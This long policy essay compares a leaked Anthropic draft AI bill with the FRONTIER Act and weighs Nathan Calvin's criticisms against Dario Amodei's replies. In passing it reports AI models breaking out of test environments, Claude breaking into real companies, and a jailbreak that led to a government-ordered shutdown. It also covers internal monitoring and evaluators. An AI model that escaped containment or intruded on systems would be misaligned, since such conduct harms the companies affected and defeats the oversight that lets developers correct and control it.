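Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three more sponsors, from both parties, and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Mollenkamp covered for CQ-Roll Call in June.

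Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws. According to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her to support one. The announcement therefore had the kind of effect on lawmakers that Amodei hopes publishing risks will have. By September, Anthropic was circulating a text weaker than Trahan's bill in several respects.

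The largest difference in the early stages of the procedure concerns the evaluators. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the biggest developers must hire an evaluator licensed by Commerce. To get a licence, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods and its staff's qualifications for approval. It loses the licence if its methods become obsolete. An evaluator also loses its licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate protection, unless it had found the problem and the company had failed to fix it.

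Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that without licences, evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Anthropic's draft resembles a system in which restaurants choose their own health inspectors from a list that anyone may join. Most restaurants might still choose a good inspector, but the dirtiest would have the strongest reason to look for a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act creates the same pressure by letting developers choose their evaluators, but those evaluators could lose their licences. The threat of lawsuits would add little to that deterrent, because the bill protects licensed evaluators from almost all claims after a catastrophe.

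The two bills differ even more on blocking models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model, including a company's internal use of it, and the order takes effect when the company receives it. In an emergency, the Secretary can do this without warning. The company then has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule on its objections within 30 days of the request. This first order lasts at most 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after a new finding of danger. Disobeying either order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

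In the hypothetical case, the Secretary could restrict the model on the day the evaluator's report arrived. The FRONTIER Act also requires an "imminent catastrophic risk", but defines it as one that is "present or impending". A serious weakness that exists today could meet this definition even if nobody expects an attack this month.

The drawback of this speed is that, apart from constitutional claims, no court can review the first order until the Secretary issues a final one. An administration that disliked a company could suspend its model for 45 days, then let the order lapse without ever having to defend it before a judge. The company in the example would lose $600 million. The Secretary could not do this again on the same facts, but one suspension might be enough to frighten a company out of opposing the government. A court that reviews a final order can overturn it only if it is unlawful,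 arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Anthropic had reason to take the possibility of such a suspension seriously, because the Defense Department had already declared it a supply chain risk.

The numerical thresholds are the same in both bills, but the FRONTIER Act has a longer list of causes. It covers help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. It also covers theft, extortion, assault or murder by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. If a model tricked banks into sending it $2 billion, this would count as theft under the FRONTIER Act. Under the three causes reported from Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to show that the fraud was a cyberattack or that the model had escaped its developer's control.

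### State laws and later rules

Both bills would preempt state rules on what AI companies disclose about catastrophic risk, on outside evaluation and on incident reporting. They would displace much of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass. Supporters of preemption want companies to follow one set of rules, and Representative Scott Peters, in an announcement from Jay Obernolte's office, welcomed uniform standards in place of fifty different ones. Advocacy groups had already objected to this part of the FRONTIER Act in July. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized the act for overriding state safeguards and giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

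Hashim reported that Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause, although it would prevent states from requiring developers to get outside certification before releasing a model. State attorneys general could help enforce the act by suing developers for penalties, and could choose to receive the evaluators' reports.

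Preemption matters more if the federal law cannot change. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and would have to review them every year. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praised the bill for licensing evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law, because evaluators can update their methods as AI improves.

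Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Only another act of Congress could strengthen the rules, and the states could no longer fill the gap. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, said that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve. The FRONTIER Act also limits Commerce's flexibility. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold Commerce can raise but not lower. If better methods let a company build a dangerous model with less computing than that, Commerce would have to wait for Congress to extend the law to it.

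| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Need a licence from Commerce |
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | The Commerce Secretary |
| When a block starts | After the court agrees | When the company receives the order |
| Role of the court | Decides every question itself | Reviews a final order, and mostly defers to the Secretary |
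| State action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Barred | No specific bar |
| Later federal rules | None for evaluators or for what counts as safe | Minimum requirements for safety frameworks, with a yearly review |

The draft was better than the FRONTIER Act in some areas. Hashim credited it with good provisions on companies' security and with ways of handling containment failures and the risks of automated AI research. These subjects were important in October because models had broken out of their test environments over the summer, and Amodei had just warned about AI systems that help to build their successors. The FRONTIER Act covers the first two subjects by requiring companies to explain how they protect their models' weights and to report a loss of control within 72 hours. It has no separate provisions on automated AI research.

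Hashim thought these gains were small compared with the losses. Mowshowitz called the draft a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He concluded that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. That judgment depends on how much one expects from the states. Their current laws mostly require disclosure, so a federal power to block models, even one that is hard to use, would add to them. But Hashim expected stronger state laws soon, and the draft would prevent many of them.

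### The shutdown of Fable 5

The US government had already shown in June that it could stop a model without either bill. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government had acted on a tip from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, about a jailbreak. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, described the order as an export control that treated AI models like weapons.

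Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology away from foreigners, so they were a poor tool for dealing with a jailbreak that Americans could use just as easily. As written, the order would have cut off a hospital abroad while leaving a domestic criminal free to use the model. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) reported that two people who work on AI policy, Adam Thierer of the institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, objected to the escalation in government intervention and argued that it should worry even people who disagreed with Anthropic's approach to regulation.

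Hashim read the October draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. That is a fair reason to want a judge involved. An official may misunderstand a jailbreak or use one as an excuse to punish a company for something else, and a company that loses its best model overnight cannot recover the lost sales.

Mowshowitz drew a different conclusion from the same episode. He wrote that the government already takes a model down first and argues later, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. He wanted a formal power to act at once, with a quick court challenge afterwards. Neither bill provides this. Under Anthropic's draft, a court would review a block before it took effect, while under the FRONTIER Act the review could come as late as 45 days afterwards. A law that let the order take effect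 immediately and put it before a judge within a week would largely meet both concerns.

However, the FRONTIER Act would have made the June order much harder to issue. The Secretary could still have restricted the models for foreigners alone, since the bill allows restrictions on particular groups of people. But the Secretary would have had to state the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would have received a copy within three days. The bill would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to strike down any order that broke this rule.

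This makes self-protection a weaker excuse for Anthropic's draft, because the FRONTIER Act, already in Congress, would have protected the company from a repeat of June. A government could still avoid the act's limits by claiming some other ground, such as espionage. Even so, a company worried mainly about improvised orders could have supported the act and asked for faster access to a court.

### Cimino's reply to the critics

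Cimino answered four criticisms of the draft, and Mowshowitz then went through his reply. Cimino conceded the most on preemption, admitting that the draft's language was "not precise enough" and promising to revise it.

He said Anthropic still believed that Congress should override state AI safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and then only narrowly. The draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers, preserved their ordinary liability law, and favoured them where its wording was unclear. The revised version would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. He said the draft included preemption partly because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not limit regulation somewhere.

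The promise on evaluators is a real concession. If states can set standards for them, California could require the qualifications that the federal draft leaves out. The promise on shutdowns is harder to interpret, because a state rule about a company's ability to shut down a model might only require a working off switch. Calvin and Hashim had complained that state courts would lose the power to order a company to shut down a model, and such a rule would not restore that power.

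Cimino compared preemption in AI with federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. But in both fields, a federal agency must approve a reactor or device before anyone uses it, and the agency can write new rules. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was not the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had set as its condition. Cimino's comparison supports Mowshowitz's point, as does the June framework, in which Anthropic had set a similar condition (Quartz, 2026). The draft's penalty for choosing an unqualified evaluator would have little effect if evaluators can certify themselves.

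Cimino defended the basic design of the blocking power. He said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but that halting a model is a substantial power and needs safeguards against abuse. He agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government could never use the power. He offered to keep discussing this but did not promise any particular change.

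Mowshowitz thought the workplace comparison was wrong because a court can balance the costs and benefits of ordinary workplace dangers, while a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He added that even for workplaces, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer. If Anthropic wants courts to treat AI like an unsafe factory, it could write the same emergency procedure into the next draft. A judge could then suspend the model in the hypothetical case for a few days while both sides prepared their evidence.

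Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's national security powers or its export controls. This bears on Calvin's most serious charge, that the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order blocking or restricting a frontier model. If Cimino is right, the government would keep the power it used in June, but the draft would give Anthropic little protection against another improvised order. If the ban on action by other officials is as broad as Stanciuc's account suggests, Anthropic would get that protection, but the government would lose that power. The ban's wording therefore matters as much as the preemption language, but Cimino did not promise to change it.

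He was more open to changing the thresholds. He said that Anthropic had taken them from California law and that they would not excuse companies from liability for smaller disasters, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. In California's SB 53, the thresholds help define which dangers a company must plan for and report on. A high threshold does limited damage there, because a company that looks for ways its model could kill 50 people will probably notice some of the ways it could kill ten. But the draft uses the thresholds to determine when a court may block a model. Even if Commerce could prove that a model was about to help someone kill 40 people, a court could not block it under the draft.

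The FRONTIER Act has the same thresholds, so critics cannot use this argument to prefer it. Mowshowitz wrote that the thresholds had always been a compromise between people worried about AI and the industry. He thought events such as the Hugging Face attack had since shifted the balance of power towards those who wanted lower thresholds.

The draft's imminence requirement may exclude more cases than its numerical thresholds do. In September, Amodei warned that a group of AI agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage in six to 12 months' time, which is hundreds of times the draft's financial threshold. A court that read "imminent" in its everyday sense might still refuse to act on that warning until most of those months had passed.

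The fourth criticism was that only Congress could update the rules. Cimino's commitments beyond preemption were vague, and Hashim took him to mean that future policy proposals would deal with some of the draft's other problems. Those proposals would help only if Congress passed them, and after passing one AI law, Congress may not return to the subject for years. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027. If he is right, a law passed that year could need changing before its evaluators finished their first report.

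## Calvin's nine charges and Amodei's answer, 19 to 21 October 2026

The argument over the draft bill continued after Cimino's reply. Constantin reported that Nathan Calvin wrote on 19 October that Anthropic's answer was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. The next day, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive after long being seen as the safety-minded company at the frontier.

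Calvin had moved on from the bill to the company that wrote it. Mowshowitz summed up Calvin's question as "what even is Anthropic?" One possible answer is that it is a safety organisation that sells AI because it needs the money and influence, and another is that it is an AI company much like the others but with a stronger safety team. Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done, most of which are easier to explain if the second answer is right.

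Amodei replied on X early on Wednesday 21 October, and by that afternoon his reply had more than 800,000 views. He called himself a fan of Calvin's investigative work and wrote that something would be wrong if people did not harshly criticise a company of Anthropic's size "basically every day". He then rejected the main point of Calvin's post.

### The charges and the answers

| Calvin's charge | Amodei's answer |
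|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic has its own team designing custom chips | Ordinary business, begun before his September call to slow down |
| 2. It has made deals for $500 billion of computing | Same answer |
| 3. Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | Same answer |
| 4. It spends huge amounts of its own computing on speeding up AI research | Same answer |
| 5. Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy drops the promise to slow or stop regardless of rivals | Defended: Anthropic needs the flexibility |
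| 6. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is weaker than the policy and binds it to nothing on internal use | Defended: Anthropic needs the flexibility |
| 7. It told Congress that a faulty setup, rather than misaligned goals, explained Claude's break-ins | Could have been handled better |
| 8. It said "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have been handled better |
| 9. It gave Congress a draft bill that would override state laws and make dangerous models hard to block | Could have been handled better |

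Amodei's answer to the first four charges contains two defences. One is that the expansion is ordinary, which would be a good reply to someone who thought Anthropic behaved worse than its rivals. But Calvin had asked whether Anthropic was different from them, and this defence partly concedes his point, since it means that Anthropic buys computing and speeds up its research much as any frontier company would. Amodei can respond that the race to the top required Anthropic to do unusual things with the position that growth gave it, not to grow in an unusual way.

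The defence about dates is better, but it gets weaker with time. Nobody can fairly blame Amodei for failing to follow in the spring a policy he adopted in September. But a chip team keeps designing chips, and a computing contract keeps supplying computers, long after the decision to start. What Anthropic did with them after 12 September therefore matters more than when it signed. The first report on this was unfavourable. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. That comparison covers many months before Amodei changed his mind, so it is weak evidence of whether he had begun to act on his new policy.

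The need for flexibility is a fairly good answer to the sixth charge but a weak answer to the fifth, because flexibility removes most of what made the promise to pause valuable.

The compliance framework differs from the voluntary policy because California law required Anthropic to write it and lets the state fine the company for breaking it. If Anthropic had copied the whole voluntary policy into the framework, every ambitious commitment would have become legally enforceable, and its lawyers would have had good reason to cut the most ambitious ones. Keeping the documents separate lets Anthropic promise more in the voluntary policy than it would in the framework. Calvin can still object that the state cannot enforce the voluntary policy, and that the framework does little to restrict how Anthropic uses its models internally.

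### What Amodei conceded

Near the start of his reply, Amodei agreed that "some of the examples you cite were mistakes by Anthropic", but he did not say there which ones. The headline of Constantin's news report includes the words "I take responsibility". According to Mowshowitz's summary, which is the fullest account of what Amodei took responsibility for, he agreed that the last three items "could have been handled better" and took responsibility for them, but also suggested that a well-run company should not aim for an error rate of zero.

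Amodei wrote of Anthropic's strategy as a whole, "I'm proud of our track record and stand by it." He did not concede that the company had grown too fast, that it should have kept its promise to pause, or that the strategy was mistaken.

His concessions mix three kinds of admission. A company can admit that an act was wrong, meaning it should have done something else. It can admit that it handled an act badly, which leaves open whether the act was right. Or it can say that any organisation makes some mistakes, which is true but admits nothing about any particular act. "Mistakes" sounds like the first kind, and "could have been handled better" is the second.

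The difference matters most for the letter to Congress. The letter contained a claim about why Claude broke into real companies, which Anthropic's own September assessment had since contradicted. Members of Congress who relied on the letter had a wrong idea of what was dangerous. Saying that Anthropic handled the letter badly might suggest only a fault in timing or tone. A plain admission would be that Anthropic told Congress something its evidence did not support.

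Amodei may believe that the milder admission is enough for his remark about second place. His reply makes the same point more carefully, saying that the race to the top works much better from the frontier, and he called this a lesson he had learned repeatedly. He seems to regret how the remark sounded but still believe most of what was behind it.

The draft bill is the hardest of the three to interpret. "Handled better" could mean only that Anthropic should have written the preemption clause more precisely, as Cimino had already said, in which case it could fix the wording and send the bill back. It could also mean that Anthropic should never have sent Congress a bill that made models so hard to block, and fixing that would take a different bill.

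### How many mistakes to expect

The point about error rates is correct but incomplete. Checking takes time and money, and a company that never made a mistake would probably be checking far too much. But the right amount of checking depends on how much harm a mistake can do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of the documents Anthropic sends out contain a serious mistake, and that an extra review costs $20,000 in staff time and catches half of these mistakes. Each review then prevents 0.02 serious mistakes on average, so it is worth the money whenever a serious mistake would do more than $1 million of harm. Few mistakes in blog posts could do that much harm, but a mistake in a law on when the government may stop a dangerous model easily could. Anthropic ought to review a draft of such a law until very few mistakes remain. A sensible error rate across everything it publishes doesn't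 rule out carelessness in its letters to Congress.

All three items Amodei conceded also involve national policy. The letter and the draft were documents for Congress, and the remark was about a White House accord. All three favoured Anthropic. The letter took some blame off its models, the remark justified its lead, and the draft would have made it harder for the government to stop its products. If these were random slips, some would probably have hurt the company.

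Amodei can fairly answer that Calvin chose the list, and that a critic looking for signs of self-interest would leave out any mistake that made Anthropic look worse or restricted what it could do. Three items picked this way cannot establish a pattern. Anthropic could settle the matter better than any outsider by comparing its other letters and proposals to lawmakers with what its researchers knew when it sent them.

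### Amodei's own list

Amodei answered Calvin's nine items with nine decisions that he said came from the same period, the last year. He wrote that all of them had been "very costly to us commercially while having strong safety benefits".

1. Anthropic supported SB 53 and other state laws when AI regulation was very unpopular.
2. It put strict biological safeguards on its models.
3. It held back its Mythos-class models from February to June.
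4. It published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked for government power over dangerous models.
5. It refused the Defense Department's terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons.
6. It campaigned for controls on exporting advanced chips.
7. It stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies.
8. It published long risk reports and system cards.
9. It pledged stock worth 5% of the company to a public benefit fund.

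Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, and was "not the limiting factor" among the many groups involved. He also said the biological safeguards are so strict because Anthropic had seen worrying results in uplift trials, which compare how well people do at steps towards making a weapon with and without a model's help.

Three of the nine decisions are more than a year old. Anthropic introduced the biological safeguards in May 2025, and it endorsed SB 53 and cut off Chinese-owned customers in September 2025. This weakens his case only slightly, because the safeguards and the lost sales kept costing Anthropic money throughout the period.

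### The public benefit fund

The ninth decision, which was recent when Amodei wrote, differed from the others because Anthropic gave away part of its own value. In most of the earlier cases, it turned away customers, delayed a product or annoyed a government.

The fund accounts for nearly all of the costs that can be counted. At the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's last large funding round, 5% of the company would be worth about $48 billion. Anthropic or its critics have put figures on three other items: the lost sales to Chinese-owned customers, the Defense Department contract and Project Glasswing's free use of Mythos Preview. Together these come to less than $1.5 billion, even if the lost sales were close to $1 billion. Nobody has estimated the cost of the Mythos delay or of the White House's anger, and either could be large.

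If Anthropic issued new shares for the gift, every existing owner's part of the company would shrink by a twentieth, so an employee with $10 million of stock would lose about $500,000. If the founders gave their own shares, only they would lose money. The company would have the same amount of cash for chips and researchers either way. The gift is expensive for Anthropic's owners, but it wouldn't slow the company down the way a delayed model does, and refusing to copy it wouldn't put a rival at a competitive disadvantage.

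The benefit to safety depends on what the fund pays for. If it paid for volunteers to repair the flaws that Claude found in open-source software, or for evaluators who took no money from AI companies, it would support Amodei's argument directly. If it paid for medical research, it might do even more good, but it would be strange to list it as a safety decision. As long as the fund holds Anthropic stock, it has more to spend when Anthropic grows. The trustees who can elect most of Anthropic's board have no such financial stake, and the fund could avoid one by selling its shares early and investing in something else.

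### Adding up the two lists

Amodei wrote that his nine decisions "far outweigh" Calvin's nine items, but the two lists have no common unit. Amodei's decisions required sacrifices from Anthropic, some of which one can estimate in dollars, while Calvin's items somewhat raise the chance of disaster for everybody else. Losing $300 million in sales offsets a rise in the risk of a catastrophe only if giving up those sales lowered that risk by a similar amount. The size of a sacrifice shows how much Anthropic was willing to give up, but it doesn't measure how much the decision improved safety.

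Amodei also answered Calvin's nine charges with nine points of his own, but the number of items on each side means nothing, because each man chose his own and could easily have listed more. Calvin might have added the Opus 4.6 break-in of January, which Anthropic missed for seven months. Amodei left out the month in which Anthropic stopped changing its training tasks so that it could repair them.

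More seriously, some items on one list reduce the value of items on the other. Amodei takes credit for SB 53, but the draft bill would have overridden much of it, which raises the question of how long Anthropic wants the law to last. He also takes credit for an essay asking for power to block dangerous models, but the draft would have made that power difficult to use. The letter to Congress weakens the credit for openness that Anthropic earned with its risk reports, since both were meant to tell outsiders how its models behave. Even the biological safeguards began as a requirement of the old scaling policy, whose central promise Anthropic has since dropped.

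Amodei's best reply is to compare results rather than intentions. SB 53 is in force, and the draft bill is not. Companies repaired flaws in their software before Fable 5 went on sale. The letter misled some readers for a while, but Anthropic corrected its account within weeks of finding better evidence. By this measure, most of the items on Amodei's list have already had some effect, while much of Calvin's list might do harm later.

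Calvin can accept all of that and still reply that the dangers worrying both men are rare and enormous. Harm of this kind usually stays invisible until it is too late to act, so a company taking serious risks can have a good record until then. He also asked what kind of company Anthropic is, not for a total of its good and bad decisions, and a single revealing decision can matter more to that question than several generous ones.

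### Competing as part of the plan

Amodei's second argument is that "a good fraction" of what Calvin criticised follows from Anthropic's theory of change. Under that theory, Anthropic has to be at the frontier to influence it, which requires chips, computing and fast research. In his September essay Amodei had described the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete", and a company whose model is two years out of date cannot compete. He therefore sees the computing deals as necessary to Anthropic's strategy and doesn't think they should count against the company.

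This is a good reply to anyone who accepts the strategy but objects to what it requires. To answer it, Calvin would have to show either that the strategy is wrong or that Anthropic is doing more than it requires.

The second of these is easier to argue. Suppose Anthropic could have kept up with its rivals by buying $300 billion of computing, a hypothetical figure. The race to the top would then explain the first $300 billion of the deals, and the other $200 billion would need a different reason, such as profit. Amodei would probably answer that nobody can buy exactly enough computing to keep up, because rivals keep their plans secret and a company that guesses too low may never catch up. That is true, but every frontier company could reason the same way, and each would then buy more than it needed.

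His argument also makes the strategy hard to fault, because a reader can take opposite decisions as support for it. Holding a model back counts as leading by example, while releasing it and spending the proceeds on a bigger one keeps Anthropic in a position to lead.

The strategy can still fail, but the failure would show up outside Anthropic. If several years pass and rivals have copied only what was easy or legally required, Amodei is wrong, however sincere he is. He could make this easier to judge by naming a demanding practice that he expects rivals to adopt, and by what date. Within Anthropic, a useful sign would be a large contract or training run that the company gave up because it would speed up the whole field. His list includes customers and products that Anthropic refused because of who might misuse them, but nothing it refused to avoid speeding up the field.

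The argument also covers fewer of Calvin's items than "a good fraction" suggests. The strategy calls for the chips, the computing and the fast research, and a company that has to keep up with its rivals may need to drop a promise to stop. But the strategy doesn't justify sending Congress a misleading letter. Still less does it justify offering a bill that makes dangerous models hard to block, because strong laws are supposed to be one way a responsible company's practices reach the companies that will not copy them. Amodei conceded the letter and the bill, so his concessions are mostly about actions that his strategy doesn't justify.

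In November, So8res (2026), who writes on the forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. So8res was unsure whether it is moral to build such a dangerous technology because one expects to do it more safely than the competition, but argued that anybody who does so takes on an even greater responsibility "to do everything in your power" to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. By this standard, the draft bill is the most serious item on Calvin's list, because a federal law is one of the few things that could change those circumstances for every company at once, and Anthropic had a rare chance to suggest the text.

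Amodei could say that his September essay was such an attempt to change the circumstances. Few chief executives have asked governments to slow down their own industry. Cimino said the essay's ideas were too new to include in the draft, but that does not explain why the draft included a weaker power to block models than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress.

### Hidden motives

Amodei also pointed out that a suspicious reader could find an ulterior motive for each of his nine decisions. He had already faced such suspicion in August, when the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Baker took this to mean that Anthropic wanted to decide, together with the US government,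 who could use the most powerful AI. Amodei answered him in another long post on X.

Others have suspected simpler motives. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* noted that many critics of the industry think its warnings are self-serving, because calling a product dangerous makes it sound valuable and established companies can use the fear to shape regulation. The article found this argument less convincing from David Sacks and Elon Musk. Masnick wrote that one could see the Mythos delay as either "the greatest marketing hype ever" or proper caution, and guessed that the truth was in between.

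In September Amodei wrote that people had accused Anthropic of hype, of "doomerism" and of trying to capture its regulators. The first two are hard to reconcile, since one accuses the company of exaggerating a danger it does not believe in and the other of believing in it too much. This supports his point. If people can explain any decision by a hidden motive, thinking of one is no evidence that it exists.

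But decisions are still some evidence of motives. A decision is informative if a company that puts safety first would be much more likely to make it than one that puts profit first. The table uses invented probabilities for four kinds of decision from the two lists.

| Decision (invented figures) | Chance if safety comes first | Chance if profit comes first | Effect on the odds that safety comes first |
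|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a government's terms at great risk | 60% | 10% | Multiply by 6 |
| Publish detailed risk reports | 90% | 60% | Multiply by 1.5 |
| Start a chip team | 80% | 80% | No change |
| Drop a promise to pause | 30% | 90% | Divide by 3 |

Starting from even odds, a reader who hears only about the first two decisions, from Amodei's list, ends up at nine to one in favour of safety, while one who hears only about the last two, from Calvin's, ends up at three to one against it. A reader who hears about all four ends up at three to one in favour. These odds depend on the numbers chosen, and the calculation assumes that the four decisions had separate causes. If the same few stubborn people were behind both the refusal and the reports, the two together are weaker evidence than they look.

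Amodei calls the expansion ordinary. If every frontier company would start a chip team, whatever its motives, then Anthropic's chip team is not evidence about its motives, and he is right to remove it from a list meant to reveal them. The team may still make the world more dangerous, so it belongs on a list of harms.

It also suggests which of his nine decisions should count most. A company interested only in profit might also have published risk reports and supported export controls, since these require little sacrifice or benefit Anthropic. The refusal to the Defense Department is much harder to explain that way, because such a company would be unlikely to antagonize the government that regulates it over two uses that few of its customers care about. The pledge of stock would be strong evidence if the owners who agreed to it also bear the cost. Mowshowitz doubted that any of the nine was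 a scheme, but thought that other legitimate considerations, some of them invisible to the public, had forced several of the decisions. We could learn little about Anthropic's character from a decision it had to make anyway, even if the decision required a large sacrifice.

Calvin's case depends less on motives than Amodei implies, because most of Calvin's comments are about what Anthropic did. The letter to Congress was misleading even if everyone who worked on it was sincere, and a bill that makes models hard to block has that effect whatever its drafters hoped for. The argument about hidden motives works well against Baker or Sacks, who claim to know what Anthropic secretly wants, but Amodei wrote that Calvin's comments came from "a constructive, honest place".

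### A list that leans towards misuse

Five of the nine decisions on Amodei's list are mainly about misuse, and none is mainly about loss of control. The biological safeguards, the Mythos delay, the refusal to the Defense Department, the export controls and the ban on Chinese-owned customers all keep powerful models away from people who might do harm with them. The state laws, the June essay and the risk reports deal with both misuse and loss of control. The public benefit fund could help with either or neither.

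Calvin's list, by contrast, is mostly about the risk of a company losing control of its own models. He worried about AI systems doing more and more of the work of building their successors, a promise to stop that is no longer binding, dangerous models in use inside the company, and a letter that played down the faults of models that had broken into real businesses. The two men were largely talking about different dangers, since a company can keep bioweapon recipes from terrorists and still lose control of a model in its own data centre.

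One innocent explanation for the imbalance is that Amodei set out to list decisions that lost Anthropic business, and protection against misuse clearly does so by turning away paying customers. Most work on loss of control happens before a model goes on sale and offends nobody. For example, Anthropic lost time when it stopped all changes to its training tasks in April, but no customer complained that Claude had refused to help. Some safeguards also protect against both misuse and loss of control. A classifier that blocks hacking attempts works whether a criminal or the model itself initiates them. However, Anthropic had switched those classifiers off for the tests in which its models broke out.

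This explains what is on the list, but it leaves a gap in the argument. Amodei counts a developer's willingness to hold a model back among the defences against loss of control. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of what hackers might do with it. Amodei's October list includes no case in which the company held back a finished model because of what the model might do by itself. Anthropic had promised that kind of sacrifice in its old scaling policy.

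Anthropic's treatment of AI research shows the same gap. In June it limited customers' use of Fable 5 for building advanced AI, but Anthropic itself kept using Claude for that purpose. Calvin's third and fourth charges concern that work.

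## Responses and later admissions, late October to December 2026

Six days after Amodei's reply, Mowshowitz answered Calvin's question about what kind of company Anthropic is. He called it "a frustrating company" that sometimes takes bold stands that require real sacrifice and at other times does deeply disappointing things. If careful, competent work can make AI safe, he wrote, Anthropic needs to fix some sloppy operations but probably can. He considered the outlook grim for everyone if the problem is much harder, and thought it would then help little that Anthropic may be the best company available.

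Amodei is committed to the more hopeful view. He wrote in his November essay that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Amodei gives no argument for this claim but has to make it, because nothing else could justify the race to the top. If even the most careful company's practices are inadequate, Anthropic is drawing its rivals towards an inadequate standard while speeding up their work on superintelligence.

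Mowshowitz also found a weakness in Amodei's story about recruits who tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever practice the company is proud of, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much that practice matters to job candidates. He still thought the effects were usually good.

### METR's work inside Anthropic

The embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised in September started work in October. *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (Linford, 2026) reported that six researchers from METR had received employee-level access and that Anthropic could not veto what they published. However, six people cannot monitor the whole company, and they depend on its tools and staff to know where to look.

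METR also reviewed Anthropic's risk report. According to Mowshowitz, it questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. Any flaws in those methods would matter more as the models become more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That is close to the doubling that Anthropic's scaling policy uses as its threshold for AI research.

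### The stock market filing

Anthropic filed to sell shares five days after Amodei's reply to Calvin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #192*, remarked that the company's message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO takes outside money and keeps the vote*, reported that the filing lists $265.6 billion in fixed computing payments, a figure that bears on Calvin's complaint about $500 billion of computing deals.

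If those payments come mainly from the deals Calvin meant, Anthropic has to pay a little over half of the total whatever happens. That amount is more than five times its annualised revenue in May. With that obligation, Anthropic could start training a model six weeks late, but it could hardly stop growing for the "extra year or two" that Amodei wanted the industry to gain.

The founders' voting power makes restraint easier. They hold 50.1% of ordinary shareholder votes through a single share owned by a separate company, so investors who dislike a delay can sell their stock but cannot outvote them. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November at $83 and fell below that price in the week before Amodei's essay. On the morning he announced the company's delays, they rose about 8%, to $98.85. Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for slowing down, though one morning's trading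 is weak evidence.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. The timing suited a proposal for legislation, because Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, wrote that they could push an AI safety bill through, though the White House might receive it coldly. Amodei proposed that a law should contain at least five things:

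1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses a new frontier model each time it starts training the model or using it internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents the model causes.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test every frontier model.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to let them in, as Anthropic already had.
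4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company waits for a set period before it uses a much more capable new model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government blocks the training or use of models that reach certain levels of ability unless safety and security have improved to match.

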